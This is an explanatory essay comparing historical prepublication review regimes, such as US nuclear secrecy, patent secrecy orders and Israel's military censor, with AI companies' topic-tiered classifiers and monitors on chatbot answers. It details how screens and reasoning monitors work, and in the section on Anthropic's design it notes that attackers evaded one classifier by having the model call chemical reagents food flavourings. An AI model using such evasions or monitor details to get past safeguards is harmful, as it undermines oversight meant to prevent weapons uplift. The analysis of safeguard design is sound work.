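# Reviewing dangerous topics before release: what earlier regimes teach about gating AI outputs

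## What is topic-tiered review before release?

Prepublication review is a requirement or agreement that a reviewer check material before its release. Governments have applied it to books, patents and scientific papers, and AI companies now run an automatic version of it on what their chatbots write. The review is topic-tiered when the material's subject determines whether a reviewer checks it, and a ranking of subjects determines how strictly.

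In July 2014 Kenneth Ford, a retired physicist who had worked on the first hydrogen bomb, sent the manuscript of a memoir to the US Department of Energy, which oversees the country's weapons laboratories. As Ford recounted in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Kenneth Ford* (2015), the department sent back a list of 60 passages to remove, ranging from a few words to a few paragraphs and totaling about a tenth of the book. The list included the dimensions of the first test device, though the Los Alamos weapons laboratory had already given Ford an unclassified photograph of the device with a person and a Jeep beside it for scale. Ford answered all 60 points, refused the cuts and published the book in March 2015.

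Twelve years after Ford posted the manuscript, someone who asked a chatbot about a lab result could run into a similar check. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched its model Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. To block them, the company used a classifier, a model that scores whether a prompt or an answer belongs to a restricted category. When the classifier marked a request as biology, the system passed it to a less capable model, Opus 5, which answered instead.

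Ford and the person with the lab result each reached a gate because of their subject, though neither had given anyone grounds for suspicion. A gate is the step where a reviewer releases material, alters it, blocks it or sends it on for closer review.

### How it differs from punishment and from peer review

Lawyers call official restrictions on expression before publication "prior restraint". In *The Doctrine of Prior Restraint*, the legal scholar Emerson contrasted this with subsequent punishment, a penalty imposed after publication. The two overlap, since fear of the penalty can also stop someone from publishing, as Emerson granted. But only review requires somebody to approve a text before the public sees it.

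American courts are much more hostile to prior restraint than to punishment after publication. The Congressional-Executive Commission on China's *Freedom of Expression in the United States*, which reprints a Congressional Research Service text, traces this hostility to the English licensing system, which required state or church approval for all printing until it lapsed in 1695. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court held that the proper remedy for abuses of press freedom was punishment afterwards. But when the Court refused in 1971 to stop newspapers from printing classified documents on the Vietnam War, at least five justices accepted that some circumstances could justify a prior restraint. People who have agreed to review are in a weaker position than newspapers. A CIA regulation cites *Snepp v. United States* (1980) as the basis for the duty of the agency's staff to submit their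 writing for review. In that case, the Court held that people with access to the agency's secrets hold positions of special trust. A company that decides what its own product will write falls outside Emerson's definition of prior restraint, because the restriction is not official.

The same text can also be subject to both review and punishment. In *H-bomb headaches*, the historian Wellerstein (2015) thought the government could technically have prosecuted Ford after publication, though he was fairly sure it would not.

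Peer review also happens before publication, but peer reviewers judge whether work is sound and worth printing, which is not a security reviewer's job. Hedley, in an account of the CIA's review board, explained that the board cannot refuse permission solely because a text is inaccurate, or because it embarrasses or criticises the agency. It can, however, reject a manuscript because of accurate information in it.

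### The five parts of a gate

Every gate of this kind has a list of topics, a ranking of those topics, a reviewer, a set of possible decisions and a way to appeal, though one or two of these may be rudimentary.

The list determines which texts are reviewed. According to the CIA's *Prepublication Classification Review Board*, current and former officers must submit anything that touches on intelligence, in any form, for the rest of their lives. This includes novels, résumés and tattoos, but not writing about gardening, wine tasting or stamp collecting. A text on a listed topic must be reviewed, but it isn't automatically blocked. Under the executive order that the board applies, information in categories such as cryptology or weapons of mass destruction may be classified only if its disclosure could reasonably be expected to damage national security. Nuclear weapons are the exception. As Wellerstein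 explains, under a rule known as "born secret", US law treats all information about them as secret from the moment it exists, whoever produced it, unless the government has declassified it. For the Fable models, the list in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* covers offensive hacking techniques, much of biology, and a narrow set of tasks in building advanced AI.

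A ranking divides the list into tiers, each with its own rule for what can be released. One common basis for the ranking is dual use, meaning that the same knowledge serves both legitimate and harmful ends. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating the components of snake venom that make blood pressure crash. *Restricting dangerous research*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how the Chemical Weapons Convention ranks substances in roughly this way: Schedule 1 holds chemicals with few or no uses besides weapons, Schedule 2 those with small civilian uses and Schedule 3 those with major ones. The convention controls chemicals, not writing, but its schedules are a clear model of a ranking. A gate can also rank people. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes programmes that give vetted security researchers and life-science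 organisations some help that the company withholds from everyone else.

The reviewer may have very little discretion. The official who read Ford's manuscript had to follow a classification guide, even where it called for deleting information that had been in a well-known history of the bomb for twenty years. Wellerstein suggested that the guide might need changing. AI developers give the job to software. OpenAI uses a fast classifier to pick out anything related to biology, chemistry or hacking. A slower reasoning model then decides where the answer falls in a taxonomy of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

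Reviews usually allow more decisions than yes or no. The Department of Energy asked Ford for alterations. Anthropic blocks some requests and switches them to a weaker model, but offers no substitute for requests that try to extract the model's hidden reasoning. OpenAI's first classifier only escalates cases for further review.

Review systems differ most in their routes of appeal. The rule in the Department of Justice's *FBI 28 CFR 17 18 Prepublication Review* requires officials to give an author a substantive answer within 30 working days. The author can then appeal to the Deputy Attorney General, who has 15 days to process the appeal. A Claude user can reword a blocked message, send feedback, or, for defensive security work, apply for a verification programme that covers the Opus models. Anthropic uses the feedback to narrow its safeguards, but its help page describes no way to get a ruling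 on an individual request.

Older review regimes have longer records than the AI ones. The table lists eight of the older regimes, with the year or decade from which each one's record is most useful.

| Regime | From | Who reviews | Compulsory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US nuclear secrecy | 1946 | Atomic Energy Commission, later the Department of Energy | Yes, by statute |
| US patent secrecy orders | 1951 | Patent office, with defence agencies | Yes, by statute |
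| US cryptography papers | 1981 | National Security Agency | No |
| US biology papers | 2005 | Journals, with a federal advisory board | No, the board advises |
| Israel's military censor | 1948 | A military unit | Yes, on security topics |
| CIA review of former employees | 1970s | A board within the agency | Yes, by signed agreement |
| US film rating | 1968 | A board run by the film industry | No |
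| US library web filters | 2000 | Commercial software, set up by the library | Only as a condition of some federal funding |

Practice is less clear-cut than the last column suggests. Ford had signed agreements to let the government review his work, and he described the department's request as effectively an instruction. Yet the Federation of American Scientists' *H-Bomb History Published Over Government Objections* (2015) points out that the department never tried to compel him, or used whatever legal authority it had over the book. Advice can also carry weight when researchers decide to publish. Researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published the genome of the 1918 influenza virus in consultation with the federal advisory board, according to *Dangerous Minds*, an article in a Harvard law journal.

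### Two kinds of error

A gate makes a false positive when it blocks harmless material and a false negative when it releases harmful material. Both definitions depend on a standard of harm, and reviewers often hold a different standard from the people they review. Ford judged that nothing in the book could harm the United States or help another country build a bomb, which would make all 60 requested cuts false positives. But Congress delegated the legal question of what counts as restricted nuclear data to the Department of Energy, as the Federation of American Scientists noted. Under the department's guide, the reviewer may have been right to request every cut.

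Uplift is the more useful standard for judging whether a gate does any good. It means what a person can do with the released material that they could not do with what was already available. A passage that repeats a published history gives almost no uplift, whatever its legal status. Some false positives are also deliberate. Anthropic describes a safety margin, a band of very probably harmless requests that its classifier blocks so that fewer dangerous ones get through. A user whose innocent question falls in that band gets the weaker model even though the classifier is working as intended.

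How many blocks are mistaken depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all submitted material that is in fact harmful. Call the base rate p. Let r be the share of harmful items that the gate catches, and f the false positive rate, the share of harmless items that it blocks. Correct blocks then make up p·r of everything submitted and wrong blocks make up (1 − p)·f, so

share of blocks that are correct = p·r / (p·r + (1 − p)·f)

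Suppose a chatbot receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 10 are harmful. Its gate blocks 95% of the harmful requests and 0.05% of the harmless ones. On average, it blocks 9.5 harmful requests and about 500 harmless ones. Under 2% of its blocks are correct, even though the gate makes the right decision on more than 99.9% of requests.

The 10 in a million is an assumption, and no one outside the companies can easily check it. The false positive rate is easier to estimate, since developers can count refusals on ordinary traffic, nearly all of which is presumably harmless. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) did this for the first week after deployment. An earlier system of this kind, described in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 conversations, or about 19 conversations. Using that increase as f in the example raises the number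 of wrong blocks to about 3,800 and lowers the share of blocks that are correct to a quarter of one percent.

Raising the base rate helps even more. If 10,000 of the million requests were harmful, the original gate would make 9,500 correct blocks and 495 wrong ones, so 95% of its blocks would be right with no improvement in the classifier. This is one argument for sorting by topic before looking closely, because dangerous requests should be more common among biology questions than among questions in general. The gain is smaller than this arithmetic suggests, because harmless biology questions resemble dangerous ones more than recipe requests do, which raises f.

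A gate whose blocks are 98% mistaken can still be worthwhile if a correct block prevents much more harm than a wrong one causes. Let H be the harm that a correct block prevents and C the harm that a wrong one causes. The gate in the example does more good than damage if 9.5 × H is greater than 500 × C, that is, if H is more than about 53 times C. The ratio is far above 53 if a correct block denies somebody real help with a biological weapon and a wrong one means a somewhat weaker answer about a lab result. It probably isn't that high for a gate against swearing. Anthropic defended its broad biology block on the grounds that misuse could be catastrophic, so it accepted the many false positives it expected.

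Another reason to lean towards blocking when the harm is uncertain is that withheld information can still be released later, but released information can't be taken back, as Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*. This reason is weaker for anything with a deadline. The CIA warns that its reviews may take from several weeks to months, and an opinion piece about a vote loses most of its value if it clears review after the vote.

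C also varies between users. A student who gets the weaker model loses little, while a drug developer may lose the use of the tool, and Anthropic conceded that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research. H also has to be measured carefully, since it should count only uplift. By Anthropic's account, without the gate it would have held the whole model back for weeks or months while the classifier improved. The company had commercial reasons to prefer an early launch, but if the account is right, those wrong blocks should be compared with a model that nobody could use yet.

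## How did earlier regimes decide which topics were dangerous?

Somebody has to list the topics a gate covers, usually before anyone knows which facts in the field will matter. The physicists who first studied nuclear fission had no list and argued over individual papers. From February 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian émigré at Columbia University, urged colleagues in the United States, Britain and France to hold back results that might help Germany build a bomb. Quist's *Security Classification of Information* attributes the failure of that first effort to poor communication with the French group and disagreement among the Americans. In June 1940 the physicist Gregory Breit arranged for a committee to read papers on fission before journals printed them. The committee sent sensitive papers to a small circle of researchers and planned to publish them later under their original dates, so that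 the authors would keep the credit.

Quist thinks the most important paper that physicists withheld was probably one reporting how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. The measurement indicated that graphite, a form of carbon, would be an excellent moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements, got them wrong and turned to heavy water, which they never obtained in sufficient quantity. The American physicists knew their measurement was useful, but withholding it was so valuable because of the German mistake, which the Americans couldn't have foreseen.

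Judging a paper by its likely effect takes guesswork, which later regimes tried to reduce. US nuclear law restricts a whole subject. Patent officials and Israeli editors work from lists of topics and refer any matches to someone else. A 2012 US policy on biology combined a list of organisms and toxins with a list of experiments.

### Nuclear weapons: the whole subject

Congress first considered a narrower rule. The bill that Senator Brien McMahon introduced in December 1945 would have left basic scientific information free and restricted only the related technical information. But legislators found it hard to distinguish the two, as Quist recounts, and decided that atomic weapons, atomic power and atomic science were largely inseparable. News of Soviet spying in early 1946 strengthened the case for tight control. The final act created a category called Restricted Data, which covered all data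 on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and using that material to generate power. The 1954 version, which the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data* page reproduces, adds weapon design and is otherwise much the same.

This is the law behind the "born secret" rule that Kenneth Ford encountered with his memoir. No official has to decide that a fact is Restricted Data, and officials can only remove facts from the category. A chemist working at home without a government contract would create Restricted Data by working out a new way to enrich uranium.

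Congress went this far because it could name the subject but couldn't yet tell which facts would matter. In the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, it described atomic energy as a field with "unknown factors" and expected to have to revise the law. Quist adds that the born-secret idea assumes a new discovery might be important enough to need control immediately. If the restriction began only after an official had assessed the discovery, the discoverer could publish in the meantime.

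Taken literally, though, the definition covers much of what an engineer needs to know to run a power station. The U.S. Code therefore requires officials to determine from time to time which data they can release "without undue risk" to defence and security, and to keep their classification guides under continuous review. In practice, most decisions about what to restrict are made in those guides.

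An older edition of the Code of Federal Regulations (*10 C.F.R. Part 1045*) defines a classification guide as a written record of detailed instructions on whether specific information is classified. A guide breaks a subject into numbered topics and either gives each one a classification level or marks it unclassified. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Understanding Classification* (2012), a booklet for newly cleared staff, lists three levels, ranked by how badly disclosure would damage national security: Confidential, Secret and Top Secret. It also sorts information into categories according to the law or order that protects it.

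The booklet gives the size of the American nuclear stockpile as an example of Formerly Restricted Data, a category for the military use of nuclear weapons that is still classified, despite its name. In May 2010 the Defense Department declassified one such figure and announced that the country had held 5,113 warheads on September 30, 2009. A reviewer who found that number in a manuscript a month before the announcement would have had to ask for its removal, but could have let it through a month after. A sentence saying how many of the warheads were at a particular base would have fallen under a different topic, because the booklet also lists past and present storage locations as classified.

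The reviewer in this example only has to match a sentence to a topic, because whoever wrote the guide has already worked out what a foreign government could do with the number. This makes decisions quick and fairly consistent. It also explains why Ford's reviewer had so little discretion, and why a bad entry in a guide produces the same bad decision each time a reviewer uses it.

The department decides whether a document needs review by its subject, then uses the guide for that subject to decide what it can release. It calls any subject that has a guide a "classified subject area". The booklet's examples include nuclear assembly systems and, less obviously, the Strategic Petroleum Reserve, the government's emergency store of oil. Staff who write anything for the public in such an area must send it to a headquarters office for review, even if they are sure it contains nothing secret. They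 can skip the review for an internal document if they are sure it contains nothing secret.

Somebody also has to check the guides. The U.S. Department of Energy (2022) reported that in its 2022 review it had verified that every topic on non-nuclear security information had a documented basis in the standards of the governing executive order. Restricted Data is based on the 1946 and 1954 acts rather than on that order.

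### Patents and news: a list and a referral

The US patent office receives inventions from every field, and its examiners judge whether an invention is new, not whether an enemy could use it. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 splits the work between the office and the defence agencies. Patent officials compare applications with the Patent Security Category Review List, a list of sensitive technologies drawn up for those agencies, and refer matches to them. The statute sets a lower threshold for referral than for a secrecy order. The office refers an application if disclosure "might" be detrimental to national security, and an agency asks for secrecy if it thinks disclosure "would" be. Once an agency head has reached that opinion, the commissioner for patents must issue the order, as the patent office explained in the Federal Register (2025).

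The list can specify a technical threshold as well as a subject. Its 1971 edition, the most recent one made public, called for review of solar generators with cells more than 20% efficient, a level that ordinary rooftop panels now exceed. An examiner can check a figure like that without knowing the reason for it. The government has not released the criteria it uses today, so the public doesn't know what the system covers, as the Federation of American Scientists (2018) pointed out.

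Secrecy orders come in three types, and not all of them require complete silence. The mildest is meant to prevent unlawful exports and lets the applicant file for patents in certain countries. The second tells the applicant to treat the technical data like any other classified material. The third is a general order for cases the first two don't fit. Each order lasts for up to a year, but an agency can renew it as often as it likes.

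New secrecy orders rose from 45 in fiscal year 2020 to 356 in 2024, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces patent office figures. Over the same period agencies rescinded only 81 orders, and the number in force rose from 5,915 to 6,471. The best available figures for 2025 come from a weaker source, an anonymous web essay titled *National Security and the Suppression of Invention*, which gives 102 new orders, 30 rescissions and 6,543 orders in force. Adding the new orders to the federation's 2024 total and subtracting the rescissions gives exactly 6,543.

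Even 356 orders is only about 6 in 10,000 of the roughly 600,000 applications that the office receives each year. IPWatchdog's *Patent Examiners' Union Moves to Enjoin Trump from Barring Membership* (2025) put the usual number of orders at about 50 a year, which fits 2020 much better than 2024. Private inventors did not account for the 2024 jump. The federation's table separately counts "John Doe" orders, which agencies impose on private inventors, and it lists none for 2024, compared with 29 of the 61 new orders in 2021. The speaker in *Your patent sucks*, a video about patent practice, gave a figure of 18 for 2025.

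The federation's table leaves out the most useful figure, the number of applications referred. The published counts would fit 1,000 referrals for 356 orders, which would mean the list picks out sensitive inventions quite well. They would also fit 20,000 referrals, which would mean that most of the inventions it picks out are harmless and that the defence agencies do most of the sorting.

Israel's military censor publishes the missing number, though editors rather than officials do the first sorting there. The censor is a unit of military intelligence. Israeli law requires news organisations to submit articles on security matters before publication, and editors decide for themselves which articles those are. During the war in Gaza the chief censor sent out a directive in English, which The Intercept (2023) obtained. It listed eight subjects that needed approval:

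- details of military operations
- Israeli intelligence
- weapons that Israel used or Hamas captured
- rocket strikes on sensitive sites
- cyberattacks
- visits by senior officers to the battlefield
- discussions in the security cabinet
- the hostages in Gaza

The Intercept found the same document on an Israeli government website. But +972 Magazine's *IDF censorship hits an 11-year low* reports that publishing the full list is illegal, and that the list includes six pages of examples of "security".

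An article on one of these subjects must go to the censor, but the subject alone isn't supposed to be enough to block it. Index on Censorship traces the stricter test to a 1989 High Court ruling, which allows the censor to intervene only when publication is nearly certain to do real damage to state security. The censor in that case had blocked parts of a newspaper article that criticised the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, and mentioned that he would soon be replaced. The Mossad was clearly a security subject, but the court ruled for the newspaper because the censor hadn't shown that the article was likely enough to cause harm.

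The 2025 figures below come from the Université populaire de Toulouse's *15 articles par jour*, a French translation of a report by the journalist Haggai Matar for +972, an Israeli magazine. The 2024 figures come from +972's *Breaking new records, Israel sees unprecedented spike in media censorship*. The last column is the sum of redactions and bans divided by submissions.

| Year | Items submitted | Redacted | Banned | Share redacted or banned |
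|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier yearly average | just under 12,000 | about 2,300 | about 320 | about 22% |
| 2024 | 20,770 | 6,265 | 1,635 | 38% |
| 2025 | 17,176 | 4,974 | 753 | 33% |

Two-thirds of the items that editors submitted in 2025 therefore came back without cuts, or nearly so. (The censor returned another 92 "without processing" and didn't explain what that meant.) Under the near-certainty test, each of the other 5,727 should have been almost certain to damage the state. It is hard to believe that so many were, but outsiders can't check, because the censor refuses to break the figures down by reason and the law forbids news organisations to tell readers that it has intervened.

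Israel's 33% is a share of articles that editors had already picked out as sensitive, while the American figure of 6 in 10,000 is a share of all patent applications in every field. The two figures therefore don't show that the Israeli censor is hundreds of times stricter. A fair comparison would use the number of patent referrals as the denominator for the American figure.

### Biology: an organism and an experiment

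The American policy on dual-use biology identified research of concern by both what researchers were working with and what they were doing to it. The government issued the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Life Sciences Dual Use Research of Concern* in March 2012, after months of argument over two papers on bird flu viruses that could spread through the air between ferrets. The policy directed federal agencies to review the research they conducted or funded.

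A project had to meet two conditions to come under the policy. It had to involve one of 15 agents, a term that here covers both microbes and toxins. The anthrax bacterium, the Ebola virus and botulinum toxin were all on the list. It also had to produce one of seven effects, or be reasonably likely to:

1. making the agent more harmful
2. weakening immunity or a vaccine without a clinical or agricultural justification
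3. making the agent resist treatment or escape detection
4. making it more stable, or easier to transmit or spread
5. changing which hosts or tissues it infects
6. making a host population more susceptible
7. recreating an agent that had died out

The second condition exists mainly to let medical research proceed without review. Researchers working on cures and vaccines for a disease generally need the organism that causes it. A laboratory might test an anthrax vaccine in animals, sequence plague bacteria from an outbreak or develop a quicker test for Ebola. This work all involves listed agents, so a rule based on the agent alone would send it to review even though it would not normally produce any of the seven effects.

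The list of agents similarly keeps routine work in the rest of microbiology outside the rule. Biologists routinely give harmless laboratory bacteria resistance to an antibiotic so that they can use the drug to kill every cell that failed to take up a new piece of DNA. A rule based only on the type of experiment would cover this technique under the third effect.

Reviewing only projects that involve both a listed agent and a listed effect reduces the work but can miss dangerous projects. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 projects use a listed agent and 5 of them are actually dangerous. Reviewers who look at all 1,000 will find one dangerous project in every 200. Now suppose that only 50 of the projects also involve a listed effect, and that these include 4 of the 5 dangerous ones. Reviewers who look only at those 50 have a twentieth of the work and find one dangerous project in about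 every 12, but they miss the fifth dangerous project.

The list of agents leaves gaps of its own. In 2001 the Australian researchers Ronald Jackson, Ian Ramshaw and colleagues reported that they had altered the mousepox virus so that it killed even mice that had been vaccinated. Weakening a vaccine is the second effect on the list, and many biologists worried that somebody could do the same to a virus that infects people. But mousepox isn't one of the 15 agents, so the 2012 policy wouldn't have covered the experiment. (Later versions of the policy changed the lists.)

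When a project met both conditions, reviewers still had to judge whether someone could directly misapply the results to pose a significant threat with broad consequences. If so, the agency and the researchers worked out a plan to reduce the risk. If no plan was good enough, the agency could classify the work, stop funding it, or ask the researchers to leave details out of their paper. The review could begin with a research proposal, so it could change an experiment before there were any results to keep secret.

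### What a reviewer has to know

These rules differ in how much a reviewer has to find out before applying them. The reviewer may need to know the subject, the exact content, the likely effect of release, or who the readers will be.

| Rule | Subject | Content | Likely effect | Reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted Data, as the acts define it | Yes | No | No | No |
| Energy Department guides | Yes | Yes | Decided in advance, when officials write the guide | No |
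| Patent secrecy orders | Yes, for referral | Yes | Yes, the agency decides | Only when an applicant asks for a permit to disclose |
| Israel's censor | Yes, for submission | Yes | Yes, near certainty of damage | No |
| 2012 biology policy | Yes, the agent | Yes, the experiment | Yes, if a project meets both conditions | No |

Subject is the easiest of the four to judge. A reviewer can often identify it from a title or abstract, and doesn't need a security clearance or much expertise. Two reviewers will usually agree on it. IPWatchdog quotes Robert Stoll, a former commissioner for patents, as saying that only a few dozen of the patent office's 10,000 or so employees work on invention secrecy. Those few dozen people could hardly review 600,000 applications a year if they had to assess the military value of each one.

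Judging content takes longer, because the secret may be a single number on page 200. Likely effect is even harder to judge, because the reviewer has to know what an adversary already has, what it lacks and whether the text would fill the gap. The graphite paper shows how much can depend on a fact that no reviewer has. Considering the reader is little help in reviewing publications, since anybody can read a published article. Secrecy regimes do distinguish between readers, but only afterwards, when they give access to people with a clearance or a permit. In *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane uses the sociologist Stephen Hilgartner's term "knowledge-control regime" for such arrangements, which allocate rights and restrictions over knowledge rather than simply suppressing it.

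Sorting information by subject is easy because it ignores the details, but it is imprecise for the same reason. Almost any subject that includes a dangerous fact also includes thousands of harmless ones, and someone who knows only the subject has to treat them all alike. The 1946 definition put the fuel of a power station in the same category as the design of a bomb. This is presumably why most of these regimes use the subject only to decide who must submit material for review, and apply a closer test before they block anything. Restricted Data is the exception, because the subject determines a fact's legal status until an official changes it.

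Defenders of broad subject rules also argue that a reviewer who has to explain a narrow line gives away the secret behind it. If a guide lets authors print anything about a weapon's casing except the thickness of one layer, a reviewer who asks an author to delete only that figure reveals that it matters and is probably right. A reviewer who refuses to clear anything about the casing reveals much less. The Department of Energy applies the same reasoning to its own staff. When classified information appears in a newspaper, cleared employees may not comment on it, even to say whether it is accurate, because the fact that it has appeared there is itself classified.

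Ford's case shows that the worry is real. He published his book without making the cuts, so anyone who obtained the department's 60 requests could use them to find the passages that officials considered secret. When the government sued *The Progressive* magazine in 1979 over an article on the hydrogen bomb, it had to give the court part of its explanation in secret.

Still, this is a better argument for keeping explanations private than for making rules broad. The department's guides draw many narrow lines, and the department keeps the sensitive guides classified. Its decisions reveal some information even when the guide is classified. According to the booklet, new employees will develop a sense of what is classified by having documents reviewed and seeing the results, and an outsider who submitted enough manuscripts could presumably learn the same way. A broader block would slow that outsider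 down, but only by stopping more harmless material.

Withholding reasons also protects reviewers who are wrong, because an author who can't find out why a passage is secret will struggle to argue that it isn't. Quist quotes Donald Woodbridge, once a classification officer for one of the department's contractors, who thought the words "born classified" gave "the professional classificationist unanswerable authority".

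How much an explanation would reveal also depends on the field. The 2012 biology policy published both of its lists in full, which probably did little harm because microbiologists already knew that anthrax and Ebola were dangerous. Publishing the detailed reasons for stopping a particular experiment would have been riskier.

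## How do AI developers gate answers by topic, and how does this differ from reviewing manuscripts?

Much like the US patent office and the defence agencies, AI developers split review into a broad first sort and a closer look. But they use software for both steps, often while the chatbot is still writing its answer.

Suppose a graduate student tells ChatGPT that a respiratory virus has stopped growing well in her cell cultures, and asks what to change. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes the checks that follow. A fast topic classifier scores the exchange for whether it is about biology. This one obviously is, so the system passes it to a slower monitor, a model that reasons about the text before it gives a verdict. The monitor places the chatbot's answer in a taxonomy of biological threats, which has three main categories:

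- weaponisation: help that has almost no legitimate use, such as getting around the checks on orders for synthetic DNA
- high-risk dual use: help that would make it meaningfully easier to design, alter, grow, stabilise or spread a self-replicating agent, even if the aim is a vaccine
- low-risk dual use: general explanations that would not equip anyone to do the laboratory work

The student sees the answer if it explains in general terms why viruses sometimes grow poorly in culture, which is low-risk, but the monitor will probably block it if it tells her which steps of her procedure to change. OpenAI now gives troubleshooting a respiratory virus experiment as an example of the help it restricts for people outside its access programmes. The student's reasons for asking make little difference, because the monitor classifies what the answer would let somebody do.

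A question about how vaccines work would also go to the monitor, and the user would get an answer without knowing about the check. A request for a wedding speech wouldn't go to the monitor.

The system repeats these checks throughout a conversation, on the user's messages, the chatbot's calls to outside tools and the final answer. Some newer models also have a faster check, in which extra classifiers scan the model's activations, the internal numbers it computes as it writes, for patterns that suggest harmful text is coming. When they find one, the answer pauses on the screen while another check runs, then either resumes or ends. OpenAI may apply literal prepublication review to users it has already flagged, holding back the answer until the monitor clears it.

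These checks come on top of the model's training. OpenAI trains its models to refuse help with weapons and to leave detailed, actionable instructions out of their answers on dual-use subjects. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that choosing only between answering and refusing works badly for these subjects, because the same question can have a safe general answer and an unsafe detailed one. The general answer is the nearest AI equivalent of the cuts the Department of Energy asked Kenneth Ford to make. But Ford received a list of 60 passages, while the student may not realise that anything is missing.

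### Why the cheap check flags so much

*Constitutional Classifiers++* describes Anthropic's design, which also has a simple screen followed by a closer check. The screen is a linear probe, which is little more than a weighted sum of the model's activations. It adds almost no computation, because the model computes the activations anyway. When the probe's score passes a threshold, the system sends the exchange to a separate classifier, built from the small model Claude Haiku 4.5, which checks the question and the answer together. An earlier version checked answers on their own, and attackers got past it by getting the model to call chemical reagents food flavourings.

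OpenAI's screen looks for a topic. Anthropic's looks for jailbreaks, which are attempts to talk a model past its safeguards, in this case those on chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Homework about cell division should therefore set off OpenAI's screen nearly every time and Anthropic's only rarely. (The classifier that blocked almost all biology questions when Fable 5 launched did sort by topic.)

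In December 2025 Anthropic tried the design on real traffic to its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the closer check, and the system as a whole marked 0.05% for refusal. If the gate had refused everything the probe flagged, it would have refused about 110 times as many exchanges, and Anthropic would have had to make the probe much less sensitive. Because the closer check can clear a flagged exchange, a false alarm from the probe uses only a little computing and perhaps causes a short delay.

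Missing a harmful exchange at the screen is a bigger problem, because the closer check never sees it. Let s be the share of harmful exchanges that the screen flags, and c the share of those flagged exchanges that the closer check goes on to block. Then

share of harmful exchanges blocked = s × c

In OpenAI's 2025 tests, the topic classifier found 96.0% of biology content, and the reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of the dangerous answers in a set of hard cases. Multiplying the two gives about 80%, but this doesn't estimate how the gate performs on real users, because the test sets were different and the monitor's set included attacks that had got past an earlier version. The topic classifier has to flag broadly because the monitor checks only what the classifier flags. If the classifier found only 70% of harmful exchanges, even a perfect monitor could not block more than 70%. OpenAI chose a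 threshold at which the classifier would find at least 95% of biology content. The company now runs more than one kind of topic classifier side by side, and a flag from any of them sends the exchange to the monitor.

The same multiplication reduces wrong blocks, since a harmless exchange is blocked only if both checks flag it. Anthropic's two checks are not fully separate, though. The final score is a weighted average with 55% of the weight on the probe, so a very suspicious probe score can tip a close decision. Multiplying each check's separate catch rate for harmful exchanges would therefore give only a rough figure for Anthropic's system.

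A harmful request also has to get past the model's own training. Either the training or the monitor can stop a request alone, so fewer harmful requests succeed than if there were only one safeguard. Suppose a model refused 90% of harmful requests and the monitor blocked 80% of the answers that the model did give. Only 2% of the harmful requests would succeed, assuming the monitor does as well on the requests that get past the model as on any others. If one disguise works on both, far more than 2% will get through, so OpenAI trains the model and the classifiers separately to make them less likely to fail on the same requests.

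### Four categories of hacking request

Cybersecurity is hard to gate by topic because attackers and defenders do much of the same work. In July 2026, when Fable 5 returned after a suspension, Anthropic published a four-category list of what the model's cybersecurity classifiers were meant to block and allow.

| Category | Example | Intended response |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Writing ransomware | Block |
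| High-risk dual use | Trying to break into a company's network, with its permission, to test the defences | Block until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to people it can trust |
| Low-risk dual use | Finding out which services a public server runs | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| Benign use | Fixing a known flaw in a program | Allow |

The ranking depends largely on how much a request helps attackers compared with defenders. Help with ransomware benefits nearly only attackers, while help fixing a known flaw benefits nearly only defenders. Some of the prohibited items are useful to both. Anthropic acknowledges, for instance, that defenders regularly use techniques for evading antivirus software, but it prohibits help with them because they are common in real attacks and can do so much harm.

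The high-risk category is the difficult one to gate. A penetration test, in which a company has someone try to break into its systems, involves the same steps as a criminal break-in. The owner's permission makes the test legitimate, but a classifier can't verify that permission from the conversation, since anyone can claim to have it.

In the low-risk row, Anthropic expects to allow many requests but still blocks a large fraction of them because of the safety margin. The developer has to choose the classifier score at which blocking starts, and a lower cut-off widens the margin. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 security requests include 20 that the developer wants to stop. With the cut-off in the middle of the scale, the gate blocks 15 of the 20, plus 10 harmless requests. With a much lower cut-off, it blocks 19 of the 20, plus 150 harmless ones. The four extra catches come with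 140 extra wrong blocks, or 35 each, so widening the margin is worthwhile only if a catch prevents more than 35 times as much harm as a wrong block causes.

Anthropic set a wider margin for Fable 5 than for its earlier models, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through. A margin that wide can block ordinary defensive work. The July list classifies taking malware apart to see how it works as benign, yet in October Anthropic's help page *Cyber Verification Program* warned that the classifiers on its generally available models might interrupt malware analysis.

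Officials who review manuscripts have no such setting, so an agency that wants them to be more cautious about a topic has to rewrite that topic's entry in the classification guide.

A software vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is working code that uses it. Anthropic wanted to stop Fable 5 from writing any exploits, but to stop it from finding vulnerabilities only where other widely available models could not easily find them. The second limit is based on uplift, meaning how much the model adds to what attackers can already do. If many models can already find a flaw, stopping Fable 5 from finding it hardly slows attackers and deprives defenders of a chance to fix it.

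A line like this moves whenever other models improve. Anthropic's draft scale for rating the severity of jailbreaks illustrates this with Log4Shell, a vulnerability that became public in December 2021. In this example, no other tool could find Log4Shell that month, so a jailbroken model that found it would have helped an attacker a great deal. A model that finds it today adds nothing, because every scanner detects it. US nuclear law makes no such allowance for facts that have become widely known.

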